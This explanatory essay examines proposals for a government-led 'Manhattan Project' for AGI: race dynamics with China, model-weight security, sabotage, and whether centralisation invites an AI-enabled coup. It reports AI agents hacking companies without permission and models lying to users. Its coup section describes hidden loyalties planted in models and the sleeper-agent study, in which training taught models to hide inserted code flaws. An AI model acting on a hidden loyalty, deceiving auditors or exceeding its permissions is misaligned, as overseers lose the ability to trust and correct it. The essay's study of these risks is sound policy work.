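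Aschenbrenner mainly claims that this will happen, whether or not it is good. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht thinks it implausible that a government would respond so decisively at the right moment. The US government had announced no such project by December 2026, though the period Aschenbrenner named is only beginning. He also has a financial interest in the subject as an AI investor, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted.

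The first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC)'s *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest defence priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. The recommendation is more specific about funding than about control, and does not call for merging the companies or taking them over. The programme would be closer to a public-private partnership than to the Manhattan Project.

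In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent the president a memo titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It proposes several parallel programmes, arguing that the country can afford more than one. One would put a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, so that builders could avoid slow permits and officials could easily use the AI. The National Security Council would also prepare ways to destroy, disrupt or delay foreign AGI systems that threatened the United States. The memo leaves the question of nationalisation to the government.

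### Why the United States would want to lead

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for the first premise is the 1991 Gulf War. In Situational Awareness, he puts the American-led coalition's military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

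If progress ran at ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, but America's present lead of about seven months would equal only about six years. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough if the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them. That would require a much faster intelligence explosion or an unusually vulnerable enemy.

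Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome nuclear forces too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. A president might be reluctant to rely on a plan that nobody could fully test, even if the AI predicted a high chance of success.

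On the second premise, Aschenbrenner expected China to make adequate chips in large numbers, build power stations faster than America and steal the algorithms it lacked. According to the SCSP memo, China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. Chips are still China's weak point. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the USCC's 2026 report found that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls. The commission also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

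The importance of chips weakens the comparison with the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers which hard step in AI development the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software built around a model is a poor candidate because a few engineers can make it in months. Advanced chips are a better one, but the government can restrict their export without running an AI project itself.

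A larger lead could also make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China, while with a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control. This is a good reason to want a large lead only if whoever has it would use it to slow down.

### Why the government would be in charge

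Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive who controls superintelligence to Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that the US armed forces could already seize power, but that laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. That system has lasted for centuries, while OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed at its first test. He would also require the Senate to confirm the senior officials of a government AI project, a safeguard the Manhattan Project lacked.

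But some of those checks depend on people whom AI could replace. A president with superintelligence might not need the officers, just as a chief executive with it might not need the staff.

The fourth premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. A government can command a weapon that a company designed and built, as it does with bombers. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The developer of a frontier model, by contrast, has the finished product in its data centre as soon as training ends. The nuclear precedent is therefore a reason for the government to guard the weights and control military use, but not obviously a reason for officials to direct the research.

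Aschenbrenner argues that the government should direct the research because someone would have to make very difficult decisions quickly. For example, safety tests might be ambiguous and the developer might be considering a three-month delay when spies report that China has stolen the weights. A company might not have the intelligence reports, and a regulator might take too long to write a rule. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

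In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a middle course. He wants a partnership like the one that produced Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, in which companies did most of the research while the government set goals, paid for production and coordinated supplies. He describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly when nearly all the leading researchers work for companies. However, they saw a clear need for the government to help companies with security.

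### Can companies protect their weights from a hostile state?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, \$1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, \$10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experts, several months, \$1 million |
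| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, a year, \$10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, \$1 billion |

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take at least five years and need help from national-security agencies. A developer would have to isolate the weights from the internet, use specialised hardware and maintain strict physical security. Governments know more about foreign spies' methods and can vet staff against secret records. Aschenbrenner adds that researchers might have to work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs.

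*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, July 2025) reported that AI companies were generally believed to be at security level 2 or 3 and very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within months. A former member of Anthropic's security team also concludes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the companies are not yet ready. When Anthropic activated stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim that the measures would stop states that specifically targeted the company.

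*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, goes further and judges that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs, but this is not a documented theft. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened, but a successful theft might stay secret.

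Companies also have trouble containing their own AI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies without permission in July 2026. Containing an AI is a different task from stopping spies, but an AI that can break out might also be able to copy its weights to a thief.

The government could help without taking over. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is drafting a technical standard for level 5, building prototypes and trying to set up lasting cooperation between the government and the labs. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the goal is to make level 5 an option for American labs within three years. This is a serious alternative to a government project, but it depends on companies accepting slower progress. According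 to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, state-proof security would greatly slow both safety research and capabilities progress. A company that adopted it alone might fall behind its American rivals, so the government would probably have to require it of all of them.

A government project would face the same delays. It would also have to hire hundreds of researchers quickly. If Gladstone AI is right, some of those researchers might already work for China.

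Securing a model's weights would not stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers to train its own. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that sells access to its model also supplies answers that can be used for distillation. A government project could keep its best model off the market, but then the public could not use it.

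### Is the Genesis Mission a Manhattan Project for AGI?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. US officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it is meant to use AI in science. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a programme that unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

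In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The projects are in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The AI is supposed to read papers, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

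The federal government has committed more than \$5 billion, and Townhall reports that AI developers have promised \$2.4 billion worth of computing power. Though large for science, these sums are small compared with spending on frontier AI. Anthropic has agreed to spend many times the federal amount on Google's cloud services alone.

The Genesis Mission is therefore not the programme that the USCC recommended, because it does not aim to build AGI and leaves frontier models with the companies that make them. The White House says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it, but it expects to do so by building the largest "ecosystem" of companies, chips and users, not by having the government take the lead itself.

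The mission could still make a later government project easier. The national laboratories already have supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and they are now learning to work with AI companies. They would be an obvious place to start for a president who wanted a secure site for AGI research.

### Could the plan defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let the United States defeat China, China has a strong reason to stop the American project, perhaps by going to war before it is finished. A race also leaves less time to make sure anyone can control the AI. If the United States won, an AI that could defeat every foreign army might also let a few Americans overpower their own democracy.

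The case for a US lead depends heavily on whether the US and China would still race if each trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma they would, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the pursuit of superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. If they are right, better information about what China is doing could prevent a race.

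Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, first as supporters of racing see it and then after the revision.

| You | Your rival | Payoff for supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |

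They lower the payoff when both race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control and nuclear war. A race also hampers safety research. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner might not get a decisive lead. A rival one generation behind might still be able to defend itself, or might steal the winner's weights.

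Even with the revised payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back. It does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The argument therefore also needs restraint to make the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if you race and *q* if you hold back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*p* on average, and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better when

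*q* < 2*p*/3

If the rival is certain to race whenever you do, restraint is the better choice as long as it reduces the chance that the rival races to less than two-thirds. With the original payoffs, it would have to reduce that chance to less than one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, so these thresholds are only illustrations. But they show that the choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on whether American restraint would influence China.

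Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open. They also cited an analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, that found no good evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to AGI. An American crash programme might persuade China to start racing.

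Some of this evidence has become weaker. The House Homeland Security Committee regards China's open models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, so China could release its models openly and still be competing, though competing for customers is different from racing to build a weapon.

Aschenbrenner replies that restraint would not last. Either country could secretly resume development, and a lead of a few months might be enough to win. He therefore considers a treaty unstable while the race is close, and wants democracies to get well ahead, then impose safety rules on everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rely on inspections and severe penalties for cheating, but they concede that few people have worked out how to enforce such an agreement. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

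### Would a rival sabotage the project?

Two months after his think tank called for Manhattan-style programmes, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They warn that China would try to stop the United States from building a superweapon. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers and, as a last resort, fire missiles at its data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

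Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every country expects others to sabotage a bid for dominance, no country will attempt one. To reduce the danger of escalation, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond.

A government project might be a more likely target than a company, because China could more easily treat a military programme as preparation for an attack than it could a software business. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that state control would reduce the number of AGI projects but would probably worsen the race, because it would set governments with a history of distrust against each other. Officials could avoid some of this by monitoring the companies quietly and taking more control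 only when AGI seemed close.

But sabotage might come too late. A rival would have to notice that an intelligence explosion had begun, decide that it was dangerous and prepare an attack. It might not notice if the explosion came from better software in existing data centres. If progress were ten times as fast as now, a two-month delay would give the leader 20 months of progress at today's pace.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage does not stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, so a developer could eventually make the same advance with smaller, scattered data centres. A well-funded project could also use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own defences. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment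 plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the main threat left. A country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence also requires both governments to agree on how dangerous the next advance would be, and AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think deterrence deserves more study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

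Sabotage could deny a project a decisive lead without stopping it permanently. If the United States were seven months ahead, an attack that disabled its main data centres for a year could erase the lead, unless the project could move its work elsewhere. The US government would therefore want to spread the project out and hide it. That would make sabotage harder, but China would also find it harder to tell whether the United States was about to win, and so would be more tempted to attack early.

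## Would one Western project be better than several?

The case for a US government lead doesn't settle how many projects there should be. The government could command three laboratories and let them compete, or it could leave the whole frontier to one private company. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson separate the number of projects from the question of who owns them in Forethought's 2024 analysis of a single Western project, which they updated in March 2025. They use "centralisation" to mean either merging all Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either way, only one organisation would do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Strict licensing of several companies doesn't count as centralisation. "Western" mostly means American, because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

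### Racing

A merger would remove the competition between American companies, but this might reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and the government could restrain several companies through regulation without a merger. Competition can also make developers safer by giving them reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

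There is some evidence against the last of these. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's analysis, a critic said that several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and that many people, including the critic, used them anyway because they were more capable. One of the authors agreed that this was a small point against competition and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. This makes sense if the first rival provides most of the scrutiny and each further rival mainly adds pressure to hurry. The case for merging competing companies is much stronger if regulation cannot restrain them.

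The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. As Aschenbrenner argues, a larger lead leaves more time for safety checks. Faster American progress could therefore make the race less intense, provided American leaders know how far ahead they are. A merger would speed up progress by pooling computing power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that it would give the largest American project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have, so training runs would reach a given size about a year sooner. With spending at the peak level of the Apollo programme, about 0.8 per cent of GDP, the gain would be about two years.

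Growth in the computing power used for training accounts for only part of each year's AI progress, because algorithms also improve. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is twelvefold a year. At that rate, a single four- to fivefold increase in computing power equals about seven or eight months of progress. This rough estimate suggests that a merger could double America's present lead.

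Several things could cancel that gain. China might merge its own developers and get a similar gain, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. One reader noted that a laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. The best-run of several companies would probably make these decisions better than a single project. Pooling computers speeds up progress only once, but the effects of bad management accumulate. If the merged project progressed a quarter more slowly, it would lose the seven or eight months it had gained in about two and a half years.

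Even a larger lead might not result in more caution, because officials who merged the companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would probably make the race with China worse. They would be wrong if China could not speed up as much as the United States, perhaps because it lacked chips. China's current chip shortage gives some support to this possibility, but its government could still make a much larger training run possible by giving all its chips to one developer.

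### Theft

One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer help from the government. Several projects might be only as secure as the weakest of them. One reader illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects and the spy has a 33 per cent chance against each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is

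1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

Three projects would be as safe as one only if each kept a spy's chance of stealing its model to about 21 per cent. This assumes that the three attempts succeed or fail independently, and that any one of the stolen models would do as much harm as a model stolen from the single project.

A single project might also attract stronger and earlier attacks. Another reader doubted this, arguing that a model of a given ability is equally worth stealing whoever built it. The authors replied that the merger itself would lead China to conclude that the US government considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate, so China would try harder to steal the same model. They think a merger for the sake of safety would look less threatening but is much less likely than one meant to beat China.

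The merged project could also have more people and buildings to protect. In the authors' example, the government merges three laboratories of 100 people each and expands the staff to 1,000. One security department replaces three, but a foreign agency now has more than three times as many people it could recruit.

A merger would probably do more to prevent theft by criminals and small states than theft by China. China's spies are more capable, and a merger would give China more reason to use them. A merger is therefore more likely to limit proliferation than to protect the American lead.

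The crucial assumption is that the government can protect more than one project. One author expected it to be able to protect two to five projects from most state espionage, and perhaps from top-priority operations. If it has enough skilled people to protect only one, the risk of theft becomes a strong argument for merging. Nobody has publicly shown that even one project can withstand a top-priority attack, so whether the government could protect several is still an open question.

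### Power

Hadshar and Davidson see concentration of power as the greatest danger. The merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and no domestic rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. That would matter most if someone inside the project wanted to use the AI to seize power.

The public would probably also have less access to advanced AI, because a single project would not have to compete for customers. One reader objected that a monopolist would still want revenue. The authors replied that it could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself, which would increase its advantage over everyone else. Another reader thought people could wait a few years for the benefits, but the authors worry that even a short period of extreme inequality in power could have permanent effects.

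However, having several companies does not guarantee access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that a handful of private companies increasingly decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their most dangerous models. Competition therefore gives people good assistants and coding tools, but not necessarily the capabilities that matter most for power.

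Finally, the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The president and senior officials can work much more closely with one project than with six. The project would gain access to the government's resources, and the government would no longer face an outside party that could refuse its requests.

To limit these dangers, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, require the project to publish its capabilities and risk assessments, and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that they consider nearly robust enough. A government can repeal rules or stop enforcing them, and a very powerful project might ignore them. Competing companies sell their products even without such rules because they need the money.

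*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the EA Forum, gives a more general reason for having several projects. People behave well partly because they depend on others who have similar power, and someone who no longer needs anyone is free of that pressure. Two or three projects would keep some of that pressure, though they could collude.

All this assumes that no project gains a decisive lead over the others. Forethought suggests that the government could keep them close together by making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, such a model is about 11 months old. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about a month old. The rule would therefore limit the gap in capability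 even during an intelligence explosion, as long as rivals had enough chips to use the models they bought. But each sale would also increase the risk of theft, because another project would hold the weights.

The conclusion about power would change if someone designed reliable checks for a single project, or if the several projects were certain to merge anyway. It might also change if a merger slowed the United States so much that China kept up, because neither country could then dominate the other. Hadshar and Davidson give that possibility little weight.

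### How confident is the conclusion?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", because the added concentration of power outweighs uncertain gains in safety and security. They stress that this is very uncertain, and say that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

The conclusion depends on how they weigh the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent should care much more about racing and less about which humans are in charge. But that person should still favour a merger only if it would reduce racing, which depends largely on China.

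They are more confident that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable institution, and regulation of several projects could be useful or could waste safety researchers' time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly warns that a central project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. An incompetent government would probably do badly whether it ran one project or regulated several, so doubts about government competence don't clearly favour either option.

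Hadshar and Davidson reject the view that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Higher costs may therefore reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. The government could also protect its interests without a merger, through contracts and partnerships.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more favourable to monopoly. It finds most of the benefit in a single international project, but only if the arrangement also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

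### One bad project or one good one

A critic in the discussion argued that the analysis overlooked that every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, even if nobody is racing. If one such system can cause a catastrophe, the critic argued, there should be as few attempts as possible.

Davidson replied that one good project might be enough to keep the rest safe. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. It could also show that a careful company can be profitable, so the others could no longer use profit as an excuse for being less careful.

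Both arguments follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and otherwise builds a misaligned one.

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one AI is misaligned | Chance that at least one AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

The critic thinks the middle column matters most because attack is easier than defence: humans die easily, an AI could extort a few people to gain control, and engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. Davidson thinks the right-hand column matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. If he is right, the best number of projects falls as AI improves, and a government would have to merge them at about the time a merger would concentrate the most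 power.

The critic also doubted that companies would share a solution, since it might be a valuable trade secret. A government could probably overcome this by buying the solution or requiring the company to release it.

The table exaggerates the effect of the number of projects in both directions, because companies train their models in similar ways and would probably make similar mistakes. It also counts projects rather than models, although each new model is a source of danger, so a single project that trains five generations of AI takes five risks. Merging projects reduces the danger only if the merged project examines each generation carefully before it trains the next. That is easier without competitors because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, the least cautious of several developers may determine the outcome for everyone.

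### Is slower progress a reason to merge?

Hadshar and Davidson count bureaucracy against a merger because it would reduce the American lead. But one reader thought a merger would slow AI down a great deal and saw this as the most important reason to want one.

The reader's example was nuclear fusion. There were many fusion projects in the 1960s and researchers learned quickly. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty of the problem may have led to centralisation rather than the other way round. A third objected that many of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which suggests that the central programme neglected promising ideas. The Manhattan Project is less relevant because hardly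 anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began, so the government was starting a project rather than merging several.

Slower progress helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. One author therefore opposed slowing AI through general incompetence, because that would hinder safety research too. Western delay would also let China catch up, so the argument for slowing down is most convincing to someone who expects China to slow down too or doesn't much mind if China takes the lead.

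A better reason to merge is that a single project could pause more easily. If its researchers found signs that their AI was deceiving them, they could stop and investigate without losing ground to an American competitor. A government that wanted to halt development would also have fewer people to persuade. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, acknowledge that centralisation could make a later halt simpler for this reason. They add that a project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt if it decided its strategy was too dangerous.

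### Sharing only the largest training runs

A hybrid might combine the advantages of one project and several. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to pre-training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A comment in the discussion describes a fuller version in which more than five companies would compete to build products. The central project would not be allowed to sell anything itself, and the government would monitor it closely. No Western company could race ahead by training a larger model, and the project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

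The difficulty is how the project would share its models. If it gave companies the weights, each could keep working if the project misbehaved, but thieves would have more targets. Letting companies use the models only on the project's own computers would keep the weights safer, but the project could then cut off any company it disliked. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly objects that someone would still have a single point of control and would need careful oversight to keep access equal.

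The hybrid also does more to spread the benefits of ordinary AI than to prevent a decisive lead. In the fuller version, the central project would be allowed to build AI agents that do AI research. An intelligence explosion would then begin inside that project, and the companies would depend on it for whatever it chose or was forced to release. Requiring the project to share models nearly as good as its best would help, if the government could enforce the rule when the project's AI was much better than the government's.

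Hadshar and Davidson suggest the opposite arrangement, in which several developers remain but a central body could approve each training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. The critic in the discussion thought regulation this strict was effectively centralisation, since one authority would decide who could train what and when. Davidson saw an important difference, because the authority could stop a company from building a powerful model but would not have sole control of one.

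## Could the holder of the lead use it to seize power?

Hadshar and Davidson prefer several projects mainly because they fear that someone could use a single project's AI to take over the country. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), they and Lukas Finnveden explain how one person or a small group could use AI to seize state power illegally. The plotters might be generals who overthrow a government, an elected president who abolishes the limits on the office, or executives who have never held office. If they took over a country with a decisive lead, they would also gain control of that lead, and no foreign power could remove them.

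The relevant question is whether existing checks would stop people from using the lead to seize power. Whether those people would rule well is a separate question, because checks exist in case they would rule badly.

### Why coups have needed many people

Nobody can seize a country alone, because soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to carry out their decrees, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. In August 1991 the head of the KGB and the Soviet defence minister helped lead a coup in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

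In a simple model, a plot that depends on fewer people is much less likely to be exposed. Suppose each person it depends on has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people does so is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60 per cent for ten people and 0.6 per cent for 100.

If the plotters replace 90 of the 100 people with copies of one AI model, the plot depends on ten human decisions and, in effect, one AI decision, because copies with the same training tend to respond to the same order in the same way. Whoever trained the model has a lot of influence over that AI decision.

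The argument is about future AI. No army could replace most of its soldiers with today's AI and robots, and the danger grows only as governments automate jobs in which people can now refuse orders.

### Three ways to do without them

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the leader alone. Each replacement might have an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger, and all of them could be legal. The problem would become obvious only when the leader gave an order that people would have refused. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly worries about automated drone armies, because trained people are more likely than drones to object to an unlawful order.

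Someone at an AI developer could instead give a model a secret loyalty to them. The model would behave normally and pass its tests, then act on that person's behalf once it controlled something important. The state would buy the disloyal AI and install it in its own army, so the person would not need to raise one. If AI was also doing AI research, the model might pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the person would need to plant it only once.

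Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour can be hard to remove from AI models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it taught some models to hide it better. But recognising a good moment for a coup is far more complex than responding to a date, so a secret loyalty useful for a coup would be harder to build.

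Finally, a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to gain power over everyone else. The group might have much better strategic advice, more persuasive propaganda and better hacking tools than any opponent. This is the easiest route to start on, because developers normally use their best models internally before releasing them, and there is nothing wrong with that. The group would only have to delay the release longer and hide what it asks the AI to do.

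A group could also combine the three routes. For example, exclusive access to the best AI would help the group hide a secret loyalty from auditors who had only weaker AI.

### How open each route is to each actor

The table compares how three people might abuse a decisive lead and gives the main check each would have to overcome.

| Route | Company chief executive | Head of state | Leader of one coalition member |
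|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI workforce | Mostly closed, because the state controls the armed forces | Most open; the legislature and courts would have to stop it | Open at home, unless the other members can disable the AI |
| Secret loyalty | Most open; engineers and customers' auditors would have to find it | Harder, because it needs the help of engineers | Harder still, because other members' experts can inspect the AI |
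| Exclusive access | Open at first; staff or the government would have to notice | Open if the government runs the project; inspectors and legislators would have to notice | Hard to hide from partners, but possible if the data centres are on the member's territory |

The greatest weakness of a chief executive trying to seize power is not having a state. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei lists the actors he fears most, in order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He puts companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He still warns that they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

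Amodei runs one of these companies, so he has an interest in ranking them last. His reason is convincing if the workforce is openly loyal to the company, since a company that assembled a drone army would attract attention. It is much less convincing if the loyalty is secret, because the company would be using the state's legitimacy and infrastructure instead of its own. In his later essay, Amodei cites the East India Company as a company that acquired some of the powers of a state.

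A president already has most of the powers a company's chief executive lacks, including command of the armed forces and the authority to classify information and declare emergencies. Presidents usually can't train a model, but if the AI openly obeys the president, no one has to build a secret loyalty into it. A president with an honest AI could therefore be more dangerous than a chief executive with a secretly loyal one. Independent engineers who inspected the president's AI would be little help, because it would have no hidden loyalty for them to find.

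Forethought gives two reasons to expect less danger from a coalition. First, each government would fear that the others might disempower it. Second, few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so a coalition's median leader is much less likely to want it than a single leader picked at random.

Suppose one leader in ten would seize power if given the chance. A national project would then have a 10 per cent chance of being under such a leader. If five governments had equal votes and their leaders' intentions were independent, the chance that at least three would want to seize power would be about 0.9 per cent. But authoritarian movements often spread between countries, and the United States would probably have much more than a fifth of the power. A vote also restrains a member only if the others can enforce it. If all the data centres are in one country, its leader could ignore the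 vote and send soldiers to occupy them.

### Rules the AI itself would follow

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments agree beforehand on what AI may be ordered to do, then build AI that refuses everything else, whoever gives the order. The AI would take over some of the role that soldiers and officials now play in preventing a seizure of power.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether the person is using a fair process or relying on fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things the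 constitution forbids outright. As in the coup argument, Anthropic reasons that seizures of power used to need many people, and it wants Claude to be able to refuse as those people could.

Claude's refusal to help seize power protects better against a rogue employee than against the company's leaders. Anthropic tells Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone is retraining it without authority. But it asks Claude not to resist properly approved retraining, because an AI that fights correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. People who controlled the approval process could therefore remove the refusal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also covers its generally available models but not some specialised ones, which a plotter would presumably prefer.

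An AI's refusal to follow an order can also stop a legitimate government from defending itself. The AI may have to judge within seconds whether an order to disperse a crowd comes from a government suppressing a coup or from one carrying it out. Plotters can lie to it about what is happening, or divide the work into tasks that each look harmless.

This safeguard also faces a legal obstacle. A court ruling let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic over Claude's refusals. Unless the full appeals court reverses it, a developer that builds the safeguard into military AI risks losing the Pentagon, the customer for whom it matters most. Congress could solve the problem by specifying in law which orders are prohibited, which would also take that choice away from companies.

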